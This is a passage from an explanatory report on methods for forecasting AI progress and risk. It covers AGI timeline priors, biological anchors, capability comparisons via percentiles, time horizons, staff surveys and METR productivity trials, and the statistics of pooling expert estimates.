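| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

An analyst who compares AGI with goals that researchers usually reach within a lifetime might choose a starting probability of 1 in 100, while one who compares it with goals people have pursued for many centuries might choose 1 in 1,000. These starting probabilities differ by a factor of ten, but the resulting estimates differ only by a factor of six, because 64 failures lower a high starting probability more than a low one.

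*Report on semi-informative priors* (Davidson, 2021) also considered measuring trials in researcher-years or computing power. Both were growing quickly, so these measures put more trials in the years ahead. The report's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, though other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. Its central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

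One reader of the explainer's LessWrong version objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, and called the approach useless rather than semi-informative. Nobody can say for certain when the trials began, but the start date has only a modest effect when the first-year chance is low. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests, raises the 1-in-300 estimate from 4.2% to 5.0% and the 1-in-100 estimate from 8.9% to 13%.

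A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests a better test, which is to apply the same prior to other technologies in AGI's reference classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. If the prior is right for AGI, it should be right for them too. Anyone who accepts the figure for AGI but finds it absurd for mind reading is relying on something besides the reference class. Historians could also check the rate, because 30 such technologies, each with a 1-in-300 chance of being developed per year, should produce about one success per decade.

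Another weakness is that the model leaves out partial progress. By the end of 2025, five more years had passed without AGI, which lowers the simple model's 1-in-300 estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. But AI systems improved enormously in those years, and most people would see that as a reason to raise the estimate. Since a prior is only a starting point, an analyst would be expected to combine it with such evidence.

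### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used analogies to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the human brain as a proof of concept, reasoning that whatever amount of computation "trained" the brain should be enough to train a general intelligence.

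It isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, so Cotra used six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists the weights she gave the three hypotheses based on neural networks.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one human brain from birth to age 32 | |
| Evolution | All the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons | |
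| Genome | A model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes | |
| Neural network, short horizon | The brain's processing power and the known training needs of neural networks | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with more computation per training example | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with training examples that can each last for years | 20% |

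Cotra gave the lifetime, evolution and genome anchors another 25% in total, and reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low.

By a rough calculation, the anchors based on a human lifetime and on evolution can differ by 17 orders of magnitude. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years. If 10²¹ animals were alive at any time for 600 million years, and each performed an average of 10⁴ operations per second, the total for evolution is about 2 × 10⁴¹. If the largest affordable training run grew tenfold every two years, it would take about 35 years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. Someone who found evolution the better analogy could therefore expect transformative AI decades later than someone who preferred a human lifetime, even if they agreed about everything else.

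In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the most informative to him, with some caveats. Developers have since trained models using well over 10²⁴ operations. If those models are not transformative, the raw lifetime figure is too low for current training methods, although better methods might still need less computation.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* challenges the use of that anchor as an upper limit, which some people had justified on the grounds that evolution did produce intelligence with that much computation. The anchor counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environments, which a developer repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. Cotra acknowledged that this would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. The objection means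 that her estimate can't serve as an upper limit, though it can still be useful. It has less force against the lifetime and neural-network anchors, which assume training environments like those developers already use.

### Using several analogies

Cotra's approach of weighting several analogies has an advantage over choosing the best one, because readers who think she gave too much weight to neural networks can change the weights and recalculate the result. They can also see whether they disagree with the analogies themselves or only with their weights.

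When analogies give very different quantities, an analyst should keep them separate for as long as possible. The ordinary average of 10²⁴ and 2 × 10⁴¹ is 10⁴¹, which is almost unaffected by the lower figure. The geometric mean is about 4 × 10³², an amount that neither analogy supports. Cotra instead gave each anchor a weight, and could then calculate the probability that any given amount of computation would be enough.

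The weights are still judgments, and no record of past cases shows that the medium-horizon anchor deserves 30% rather than 10%. Adding analogies also helps less when they share an assumption. Five of the six anchors depend on an estimate of the brain's processing power, so an error in that estimate would shift all five in the same direction.

A more serious objection is that experts may choose cases to fit a conclusion they already hold. Armstrong and Green warn against confusing structured analogies with the common practice of using analogies to justify a decision the forecaster or client prefers, but their procedure doesn't fully prevent this. An expert who expects disaster can list nuclear weapons and engineered viruses and rate both as very similar to AI, while an optimist can list electricity and the pocket calculator. The administrator would apply the rule correctly to both lists. The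 experts in the conflict experiment probably cared little which side won, so we can learn little from it about how the method works when people have strong views.

Experts may recall cases selectively even when they have no preference. Goldwater et al. (2021) describe laboratory findings that people tend to recall cases with similar subject matter, which may be less useful than cases with the same underlying structure. Microbiologists studied at work often used analogies that were similar in both respects, so specialists may do better than laboratory subjects. Still, an AI expert asked for analogies may think of other computer technologies first, whether or not they carry similar risks.

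An analyst can make it harder to pick convenient cases by writing down what qualifies as a case before anyone looks at the outcomes. One person can then collect every case that qualifies, and others can rate the similarity from descriptions that omit the outcomes. The film study had a partial safeguard, because its raters had to choose from a database. The analyst could also ask each expert for the best case against her own forecast.

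Recalculating the estimate with one case changed at a time also shows how much it depends on each case. For example, the $10 billion figure for NotPetya's damage is approximate. If the true figure was $9 billion, no leak year has produced a worm above the threshold, and the estimate based on leak years falls from 67% to 33%.

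## Describing AI capability by comparison with people and earlier models

People use analogies to describe an AI system's abilities as well as its risks. They might say that a model works like a junior researcher, or that it is as big a step forward as the last model was. Neither comparison is a measurement yet. The first leaves open which researcher, which tasks, and how much time and help each side gets, and the second has no unit for the size of a step.

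These details can change the answer a lot. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips. It treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to 8 hours of an expert's work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours. In its 2026 system card (a published report of a new model's test results) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. The same model therefore did the equivalent of less than 8 hours of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 hours with the experimental one.

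### Why a ranking is not enough

Two other tests in the same system card show why putting models in order doesn't reveal how far apart they are.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |

Both tests rank the models in the same order. On the robot test, the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was nearly seven times as large as the step before it. On the training test, the two steps were almost equal if you subtract the scores (17.5 and 17.9), but the earlier step was larger if you divide them (a factor of 2.1, then 1.5). Describing Mythos Preview as "as big a step as the last one" could therefore be right, far too low or somewhat too high, depending on the test and on how the steps are calculated.

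Anthropic put a question like this to 16 of its staff when it released Opus 4.6. None of them thought Opus 4.6 had improved on Opus 4.5 by more than Opus 4.5 had improved on its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. They could have given the same answer whether the newer improvement was nine-tenths as large as the earlier one or only one-tenth.

An expert can add a scale to a comparison by saying where the model falls within the range of human ability, how much it multiplies someone's output, or how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can do.

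### Percentiles and gaps between people

A percentile is the simplest way to place a model among people. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could predict how well RNA sequences work and design better ones. Specialists in machine learning and biology did the same task, spending no more than two to three hours on it. On average, the model beat the 75th percentile of the specialists at design and the 90th at prediction, but it did not beat the best person at either. This is much more informative than saying the model is "like an expert", because it specifies the task, the people and the time allowed.

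But a percentile is only a rank, so if most of the specialists had similar scores, a small improvement could move the model from the 75th percentile to the 90th. The result also applies only to the test. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which experts average 22%, but when people with PhD-level expertise used it to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, their protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18.

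Percentiles also stop at the best person, so they can't describe a system that is better than everyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to extend the scale beyond the best human in its scenario AI 2027. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines a *superhuman* AI researcher as a system that can do the best human AI researcher's job, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It defines a *superintelligent* AI researcher as better than the superhuman one by twice the gap between the superhuman one and an automated version of the median researcher at a leading AI company.

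This definition depends on how you measure the gap. Suppose the best researcher achieves six times as much as the median one. If the gap is a difference, it equals five times the median researcher's output, and two more gaps bring the total to 16 times the median. If the gap is a ratio, it is a factor of six, and two more gaps give 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 times the median, which is 13.5 times as high. No researcher has ever worked at either level, so we have no evidence about which reading is better. The gap also depends on who is in the comparison, since the best of 10,000 researchers will probably be further above the median than the best of 100.

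The project's definition of a superhuman coder is easier to check. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers would need to run 3,000 agents. Even if all its engineers were as fast as the best one, the agents could do 900 times as much coding as the engineers. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because the definition doesn't cover deciding what to research.

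More recently, the AI Futures Project has forecast when AI will reach a milestone it calls the automated coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Like a reference lottery, this definition replaces a hard numerical question with a choice between two options. But a company can depend heavily on a tool that doesn't resemble its staff. For example, many firms would probably rather lose a whole department than stop using computers.

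### What fraction of the distance to human level?

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about 15 AI experts how far their subfield had come in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level ability. They generally thought it had covered less than 10% of the distance, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014).

If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years, and the pace stays constant, it will need another t/f − t years. An expert who says the field has covered 10% in 20 years implies another 180 years, while one who says 5% implies another 380. Few people could justify choosing one of these estimates over the other, but the choice moves the projected date by 200 years.

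AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies this calculation to Hanson's survey and to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The answers from Hanson's experts implied a median date of 2392 for human-level AI. In the 2016 survey, researchers estimated what fraction of the distance their area had covered since they started working in it, and the 107 usable answers gave a median of 2056.

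The 2016 survey also asked researchers directly how many years it would take to have a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Their median answer was 40 years, which gives 2056, the same year as the fraction method. This match is only limited support for the fraction method, because answers were less consistent when the survey asked about dates in other ways, and the implied date depended heavily on how long people had worked in the field.

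| Time in the field | Answers | Median implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 2162 |

If the survey had reached mostly veterans, the two methods would not have agreed. Veterans' answers may imply later dates because they average in decades of slow progress, and 67% of the respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. If a field has covered 10% of the distance to human level and the total distance covered doubles every five years, it will reach human level in about 17 years, instead of 180 at a constant rate. Newer researchers may also have overrated the progress they had seen.

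It is also hard to explain why people who described the whole of machine learning implied human-level performance by 2052, while people who described a narrower area implied 2064. Progress across the whole field should not be faster than progress in its typical parts. The respondents probably weren't all measuring the same kind of distance. Both surveys included *natural language processing* (work on ordinary human language), and progress in that area since then makes four more centuries look far too long.

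Some later models define the fraction more clearly. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson and Epoch AI split AI research and development into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Others can check a list of tasks, although they may disagree about how much each task matters.

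### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic has asked its staff this question because its safety policy called for extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests had become less useful for judging whether a model could do so. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that Anthropic relied mainly on the staff survey.

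| Model | Staff surveyed | Question about replacement | Answers | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Could it completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | 2 called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it met the policy's threshold | Median 100%, mean 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, including people in general research and maintenance roles | Is it over 50% likely that three months of better tools would make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% |
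| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Is it a drop-in replacement now, or could three months of work on its scaffold make it one? | 1 thought it already was; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Not part of the reported survey results |

A gain of 100% means twice the output. Opus 4.5 met both conditions that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out the threshold: fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher, and their median productivity estimate was below 3x.

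The median was the same for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the newer model may still have been more useful. Anthropic recruited the first group mostly from heavy users of Claude Code, its coding tool, and deliberately chose a broader second group. The means are also sensitive to extreme answers. If one person gave the 700% estimate for Opus 4.6, leaving it out would lower the mean from 152% to about 115%.

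Anthropic contacted the five people who had said that Opus 4.6 could be, or soon would be, a replacement. It concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so it reported the final count as 0 of 16. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, criticised this result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* because one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR also warned that contacting only the people whose answers implied a higher risk could push the result down.

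A larger problem was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance", so if all 16 people had put the chance at 45%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage. Staff also learned from the title and introduction that the survey would be used to help decide whether the model met the threshold, and METR thought this might have nudged them towards saying no. The sample was also small. Even if it had been random and all 16 people had clearly said no, as many as 17% of the staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

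METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports that anyone had used it to automate a dangerous field. METR also argued that ruling out the replacement of researchers is not enough, because progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people kept their jobs but only chose the direction of the research.

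Anthropic did not question participants again after the Mythos Preview survey, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers. It judged the model mainly from daily use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the model as "well below the capability level of our human engineers". This is a useful judgment from people who work with the model, but like "junior researcher", it has no unit of measurement.

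### Can people tell how much faster AI makes them?

People who say AI makes them twice as productive are comparing their work with what they would have done without it, which they never see. METR tested how well people make this comparison in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers forecast the effect of AI before starting and estimated it again afterwards.

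| | Change in time per task | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32× |
| Estimate after the tasks | 20% less | 1.25× |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84× |

AI slowed the developers down, though they thought it had sped them up. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, and even a 2% slowdown is far from what the developers believed. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

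A trial of sixteen people using tools from early 2025 is not enough evidence to justify dividing every self-reported multiplier by 1.5, and METR (2026) knows of no other study that compares survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. The trial does show that people can misjudge how tools affect their own work, and can even get the direction of the effect wrong.

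METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

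These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to do such tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

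### Faster tasks, more valuable work and faster progress

Even an accurate estimate of speed may not be what an analyst needs. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

METR gives an example of how the two can differ. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and works at normal speed for the rest of the week. Without AI, the same work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic could honestly claim to be 3.9 times as fast. But the academic probably wouldn't have built the website without AI. Anthropic's study of its own staff also found engineers taking on tasks they had previously neglected.

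METR tried to make the value questions more concrete. For example, it asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire. Respondents still gave different answers to different questions, even when METR had expected the questions to be equivalent. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value measures. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

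The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. This is close to the 1.32 times that the developers forecast in METR's first trial, where the measured figure was 0.84. Self-reports can therefore be consistent without being accurate. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. They may have corrected for the bias their organisation had discovered, corrected too much, or done work that benefits less from AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, which is another reason for caution.

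Some researchers estimate the time saved from records of the work instead. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and found that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to write the code that 41 people contributed to OpenAI's Codex project. By this estimate, on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced code that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Both organisations treat such figures as upper limits, partly because people choose different work when AI makes that work quick to do.

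An estimate of how much AI raises one person's productivity doesn't directly show how much it speeds up AI progress. Suppose coding takes up half of a research project, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic expects that doubling the rate of progress would take far more than doubling staff or output per person.

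The same card reports a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. The figure attracted attention because its meaning was unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward interpretation, which is that Anthropic would be indifferent between its current situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour. That is a far stronger claim than saying that people finish some tasks four times as fast, and the post's title says that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten its author's AI timelines.

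### The time a skilled person needs

METR's time horizon doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of a model. METR measures or estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which ones the model can complete. The model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. If h is the time horizon, the probability that it completes a task that takes a person time t is roughly

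1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 36-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with half a day's work, and it says nothing about how long the model itself takes.

The time horizon measures the size of the steps between models. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and it later put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR changed its calculations in between, but this lowered recent values by no more than 20%, so the horizon clearly more than doubled. The median productivity gain in Anthropic's staff surveys was 100% for both models. A change in who took the survey may partly explain why the median didn't rise with the horizon. Even so, a model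 that can do tasks twice as long won't necessarily double anyone's output, because people may rarely need such tasks or may spend the time they save checking the results.

The scale is currently unreliable above about 16 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks could not support precise estimates above that. METR can't yet distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a horizon of several weeks.

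*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in a combined benchmark score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into about 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, this gives 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours, for Mythos Preview. The estimate turns "a big step" into a definite number, but it is more than five times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. It also assumes that benchmark scores and time horizons keep the same relationship at that level.

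Tasks that take people the same time can also be very different. Mythos Preview passed Anthropic's 40-hour threshold on two of the three tests that had one. These were well-defined problems with automatic scoring. But in a survey, staff listed managing week-long, ambiguous tasks among the model's main weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had shown the same pattern. It sometimes finished a task that would take a junior researcher a week in less than a day, but with help.

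An analyst who hears that a model is "like a junior researcher" should therefore ask what kind of task the comparison covers, as well as how long the task is. A more useful claim would be that the model, without help, completes half of the clearly specified coding tasks that take a first-year researcher two days. Someone could test that claim, and another expert could dispute a specific part of it.

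Forecasters also seem to care about both the length and the kind of task. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently AI uses it. If tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median probability would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. Both groups thought beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, would be weak evidence, since many already expected AI to master those by 2027.

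## How much experts' estimates vary, and what pooling removes

The experts whose median was 20.5% may have nearly agreed, or some may have answered 1% and others 90%. Pooling combines several experts' estimates into one by a stated rule, such as taking the median. It cancels only some of the variation between answers, so an analyst needs to know where the variation comes from.

### People, occasions and wordings

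An expert's answer depends on the expert, the day, and how the analyst words the question. Suppose many experts estimate the same AI risk, and the analyst takes the base-10 logarithm of each answer. The experts' settled opinions have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of 0.7, a factor of about 5. Each expert's answer also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of about 2. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add, so one answer from a randomly chosen expert has a variance of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

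If the analyst asks one expert on ten different days and averages her answers, only the day-to-day part of the variance shrinks, and the total falls to 0.50. Asking ten experts once each reduces the total to 0.058. Repeated questions are still useful for measuring the day-to-day part. If the noise on two days is independent, the variance of that noise is half the average squared difference between the two answers. The expert needs enough time between questions to forget her first answer, but if important news arrives before the second, she may have a good reason to change her answer.

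Pooling does not remove the effects of question wording, because everyone on a panel usually answers the same question. If the wording raises all the answers, a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated figure. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, while the median for fully automating human labour was 2116. The researchers also gave a higher median probability to human extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI than to the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind, which include loss of control. Recruiting more researchers would not have removed either inconsistency. Measuring the effect of wording would require a randomized experiment like the one suggested for the XPT's public survey.

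### Bias, noise and correlation

Suppose each expert's estimate equals the true value plus a shared bias *b* and some noise of her own, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². If the noise is independent, the average of *n* estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

More experts reduce the second term and leave the first unchanged. If the noise of any two experts has a correlation of ρ, the expected squared error is instead

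b² + σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As more experts are added, the noise term now falls towards ρσ². If the correlation ρ is 0.3, pooling even an unlimited number of experts removes only as much noise as pooling 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

The table applies these formulas to the logarithms of the estimates. It assumes that the experts share a bias of a factor of 2 and that their individual noise has a standard deviation of a factor of 5. It shows the typical error of the average (the square root of the expected squared error), converted back to a factor.

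| Experts | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

AI experts' errors are probably correlated, because many of them read the same papers and rely on the same few forecasts. But correlated answers are not always a bad sign. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bias, Information, Noise* that people may agree because they share good information or because they share a misconception.

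They also note that it is difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event. Ten experts who all put a risk at 3% could be wrong by a factor of 100, and nothing in their answers would reveal it. An analyst who has forecasts of many events and a record of what happened can check whether the errors tend to run in one direction, but there is no such record for human extinction.

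### Agreeing on the order but not the amount

People with very similar opinions can still give very different numbers if they have no common reference point. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, showed this with punitive damages, which a US court can order a wrongdoer to pay as punishment on top of compensation.

The participants were 899 people recruited from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short descriptions of someone suing a company over an injury, and assumed that the company already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third set the punishment in dollars. The ten cases came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the harm to the victim.

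*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports that men and women, different ethnic groups, and people of different ages and incomes ranked the cases in almost the same order by how much punishment each deserved. The median correlation between groups' average ratings was 0.99.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and treating the median as the verdict. They repeated this with new juries and checked how closely the two sets of verdicts matched across the 28 versions.

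| What the jury decided | Correlation, 12-person juries | Correlation, 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment rating | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The case with the highest punishment rating had a median award of $2 million, but the 95% range for simulated juries ran from $500,000 to $15 million. A company could therefore pay 30 times as much for the same behaviour, depending on which 12 people heard the case.

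The dollar scale has no upper limit, and participants had no example of a typical award. Psychologists see similar results when they ask people to rate sounds using any numbers they like. One person may give a sound a 200 and another a 10. If the first person then gives a louder sound a 500, the second will probably give it a 25, so both rate it 2.5 times as loud as the first sound. Experimenters can reduce the disagreement by telling everyone to call a particular sound 5. In a 1997 experiment by Saks and colleagues, information about awards for similar injuries likewise made people's awards for pain and suffering much more consistent.

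A probability has a definite meaning, unlike a loudness rating, but an expert with no feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% still has to choose her own reference point. This may be why changing the format in the XPT's public survey affected estimates of total extinction risk far more than estimates of AI's share of it.

Sunstein and colleagues also converted each jury's punishment rating into dollars, using a curve fitted to the whole sample's median awards. In the typical case, asking juries for dollars directly produced 2.18 times as much error in predicting the sample's median award as the conversion did. In one case with a median of $1 million, the conversion reduced the typical error from about $913,000 to $402,000. AI researchers could similarly ask experts to rate risks on a fixed scale and then convert the ratings to probabilities. But if the curve were fitted to the panel's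 own probabilities, and most of those were ten times too high, the converted ones would be too.

The experiment may exaggerate how erratic the awards were, because a few huge awards can greatly lower a correlation calculated in dollars. Other researchers have found that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues accept this, but reply that companies pay in dollars, not logarithms of dollars. Their participants also read short summaries and did not hear lawyers or discuss the cases. Exxon, which had an obvious stake in the subject, paid for the study. Discussion might not have helped, though. Feigenson, in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviews a book that reports roughly twenty experiments, in which deliberation increased both the size and variability of awards.

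### How ratio errors multiply

Noise in individual estimates also grows when an analyst multiplies them together. Suppose a model of one kind of cyberattack multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes without AI, the increase in attempts due to AI, the success rate and the damage per success. The best estimates give $100 million in damage a year. For each of the five estimates, there is about a 68% chance (one standard deviation) that the true value is between half and twice the estimate.

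If the five errors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is then √5 × ln 2, or about 1.55. Since e^1.55 is about 4.7, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7, and its 68% range is about $21 million to $470 million.

If the errors are fully correlated, they all go in the same direction and none cancel. The uncertainty is then a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the range is about $3 million to $3.2 billion. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 15. One expert who supplies all five numbers could easily make correlated errors, because an expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill.

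Pooling estimates from four independent experts for each quantity would reduce each quantity's uncertainty from a factor of 2 to a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and the product's uncertainty from a factor of 4.7 to about 2.2. Pooling would not remove a bias that the experts share, and that bias would compound as it does in a chain of ratios.

Splitting a problem into five parts is worthwhile only if it gives a more accurate answer than a direct estimate. An expert who could directly estimate the total damage to within a factor of 3 would do better without the five-part model, but if her direct estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 10, the model would improve it even though the errors in the parts multiply.

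The analyst also has to decide whether to report the median or the mean. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, $100 million is the median damage. The mean is 3.3 times as high, about $330 million, because an error that multiplies the damage by some factor adds more dollars than an error that divides it by the same factor removes. A government that wants the expected loss needs the mean.

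### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

Five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.8% and their median is 3%.

Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. These experts' log-odds average −3.44, which corresponds to odds of about 0.032, or a probability of about 3.1%.

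The geometric mean of the probabilities is less suitable because it gives 2.7% for a catastrophe and 84.5% for no catastrophe, which add up to only 87%. If we average the odds this way instead, the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

The next table shows how each rule responds if one of the five experts had given a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 50% becomes 99% |
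|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.8% | 12.8% | 22.6% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.1% | 0.8% | 7.5% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answers and barely changes when the lowest one falls by a factor of a thousand. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, which is useful if those answers are jokes or typing errors but loses information if they reflect real knowledge. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends.

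A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero. Some XPT superforecasters gave exactly zero as the probability that AI causes human extinction. An analyst can replace zeros with a small number, but the pooled estimate then depends on the number chosen. If the lowest of the five experts' estimates had been 0%, replacing it with 0.01%, as Satopää and colleagues did for political forecasts, would give a pooled estimate of 2.0%. Replacing it with one in a billion would give 0.2%.

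The best rule depends on why the experts disagree and how the analyst will use the result. If she thinks one of the five has the right picture of AI but has no idea which, she can give each a one-in-five chance of being right, which leads to the mean, 12.8%. If she thinks all five have roughly the same picture and their odds differ through random errors in both directions, the geometric mean of odds is a better choice. To summarize what a typical panel member believes, she can use the median.

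These choices can reverse a decision. A government that had promised to act on any risk above 5% would act on the mean but not on the other two. The analyst should choose the rule before seeing the answers, or at least report the result under each rule.

### What a median can hide

Experts can have the same median estimate whether or not they agree. The median is 3% for experts who answer 2.5%, 2.8%, 3%, 3.2% and 3.5%, and it is also 3% for experts who answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 3%, 40% and 95%.

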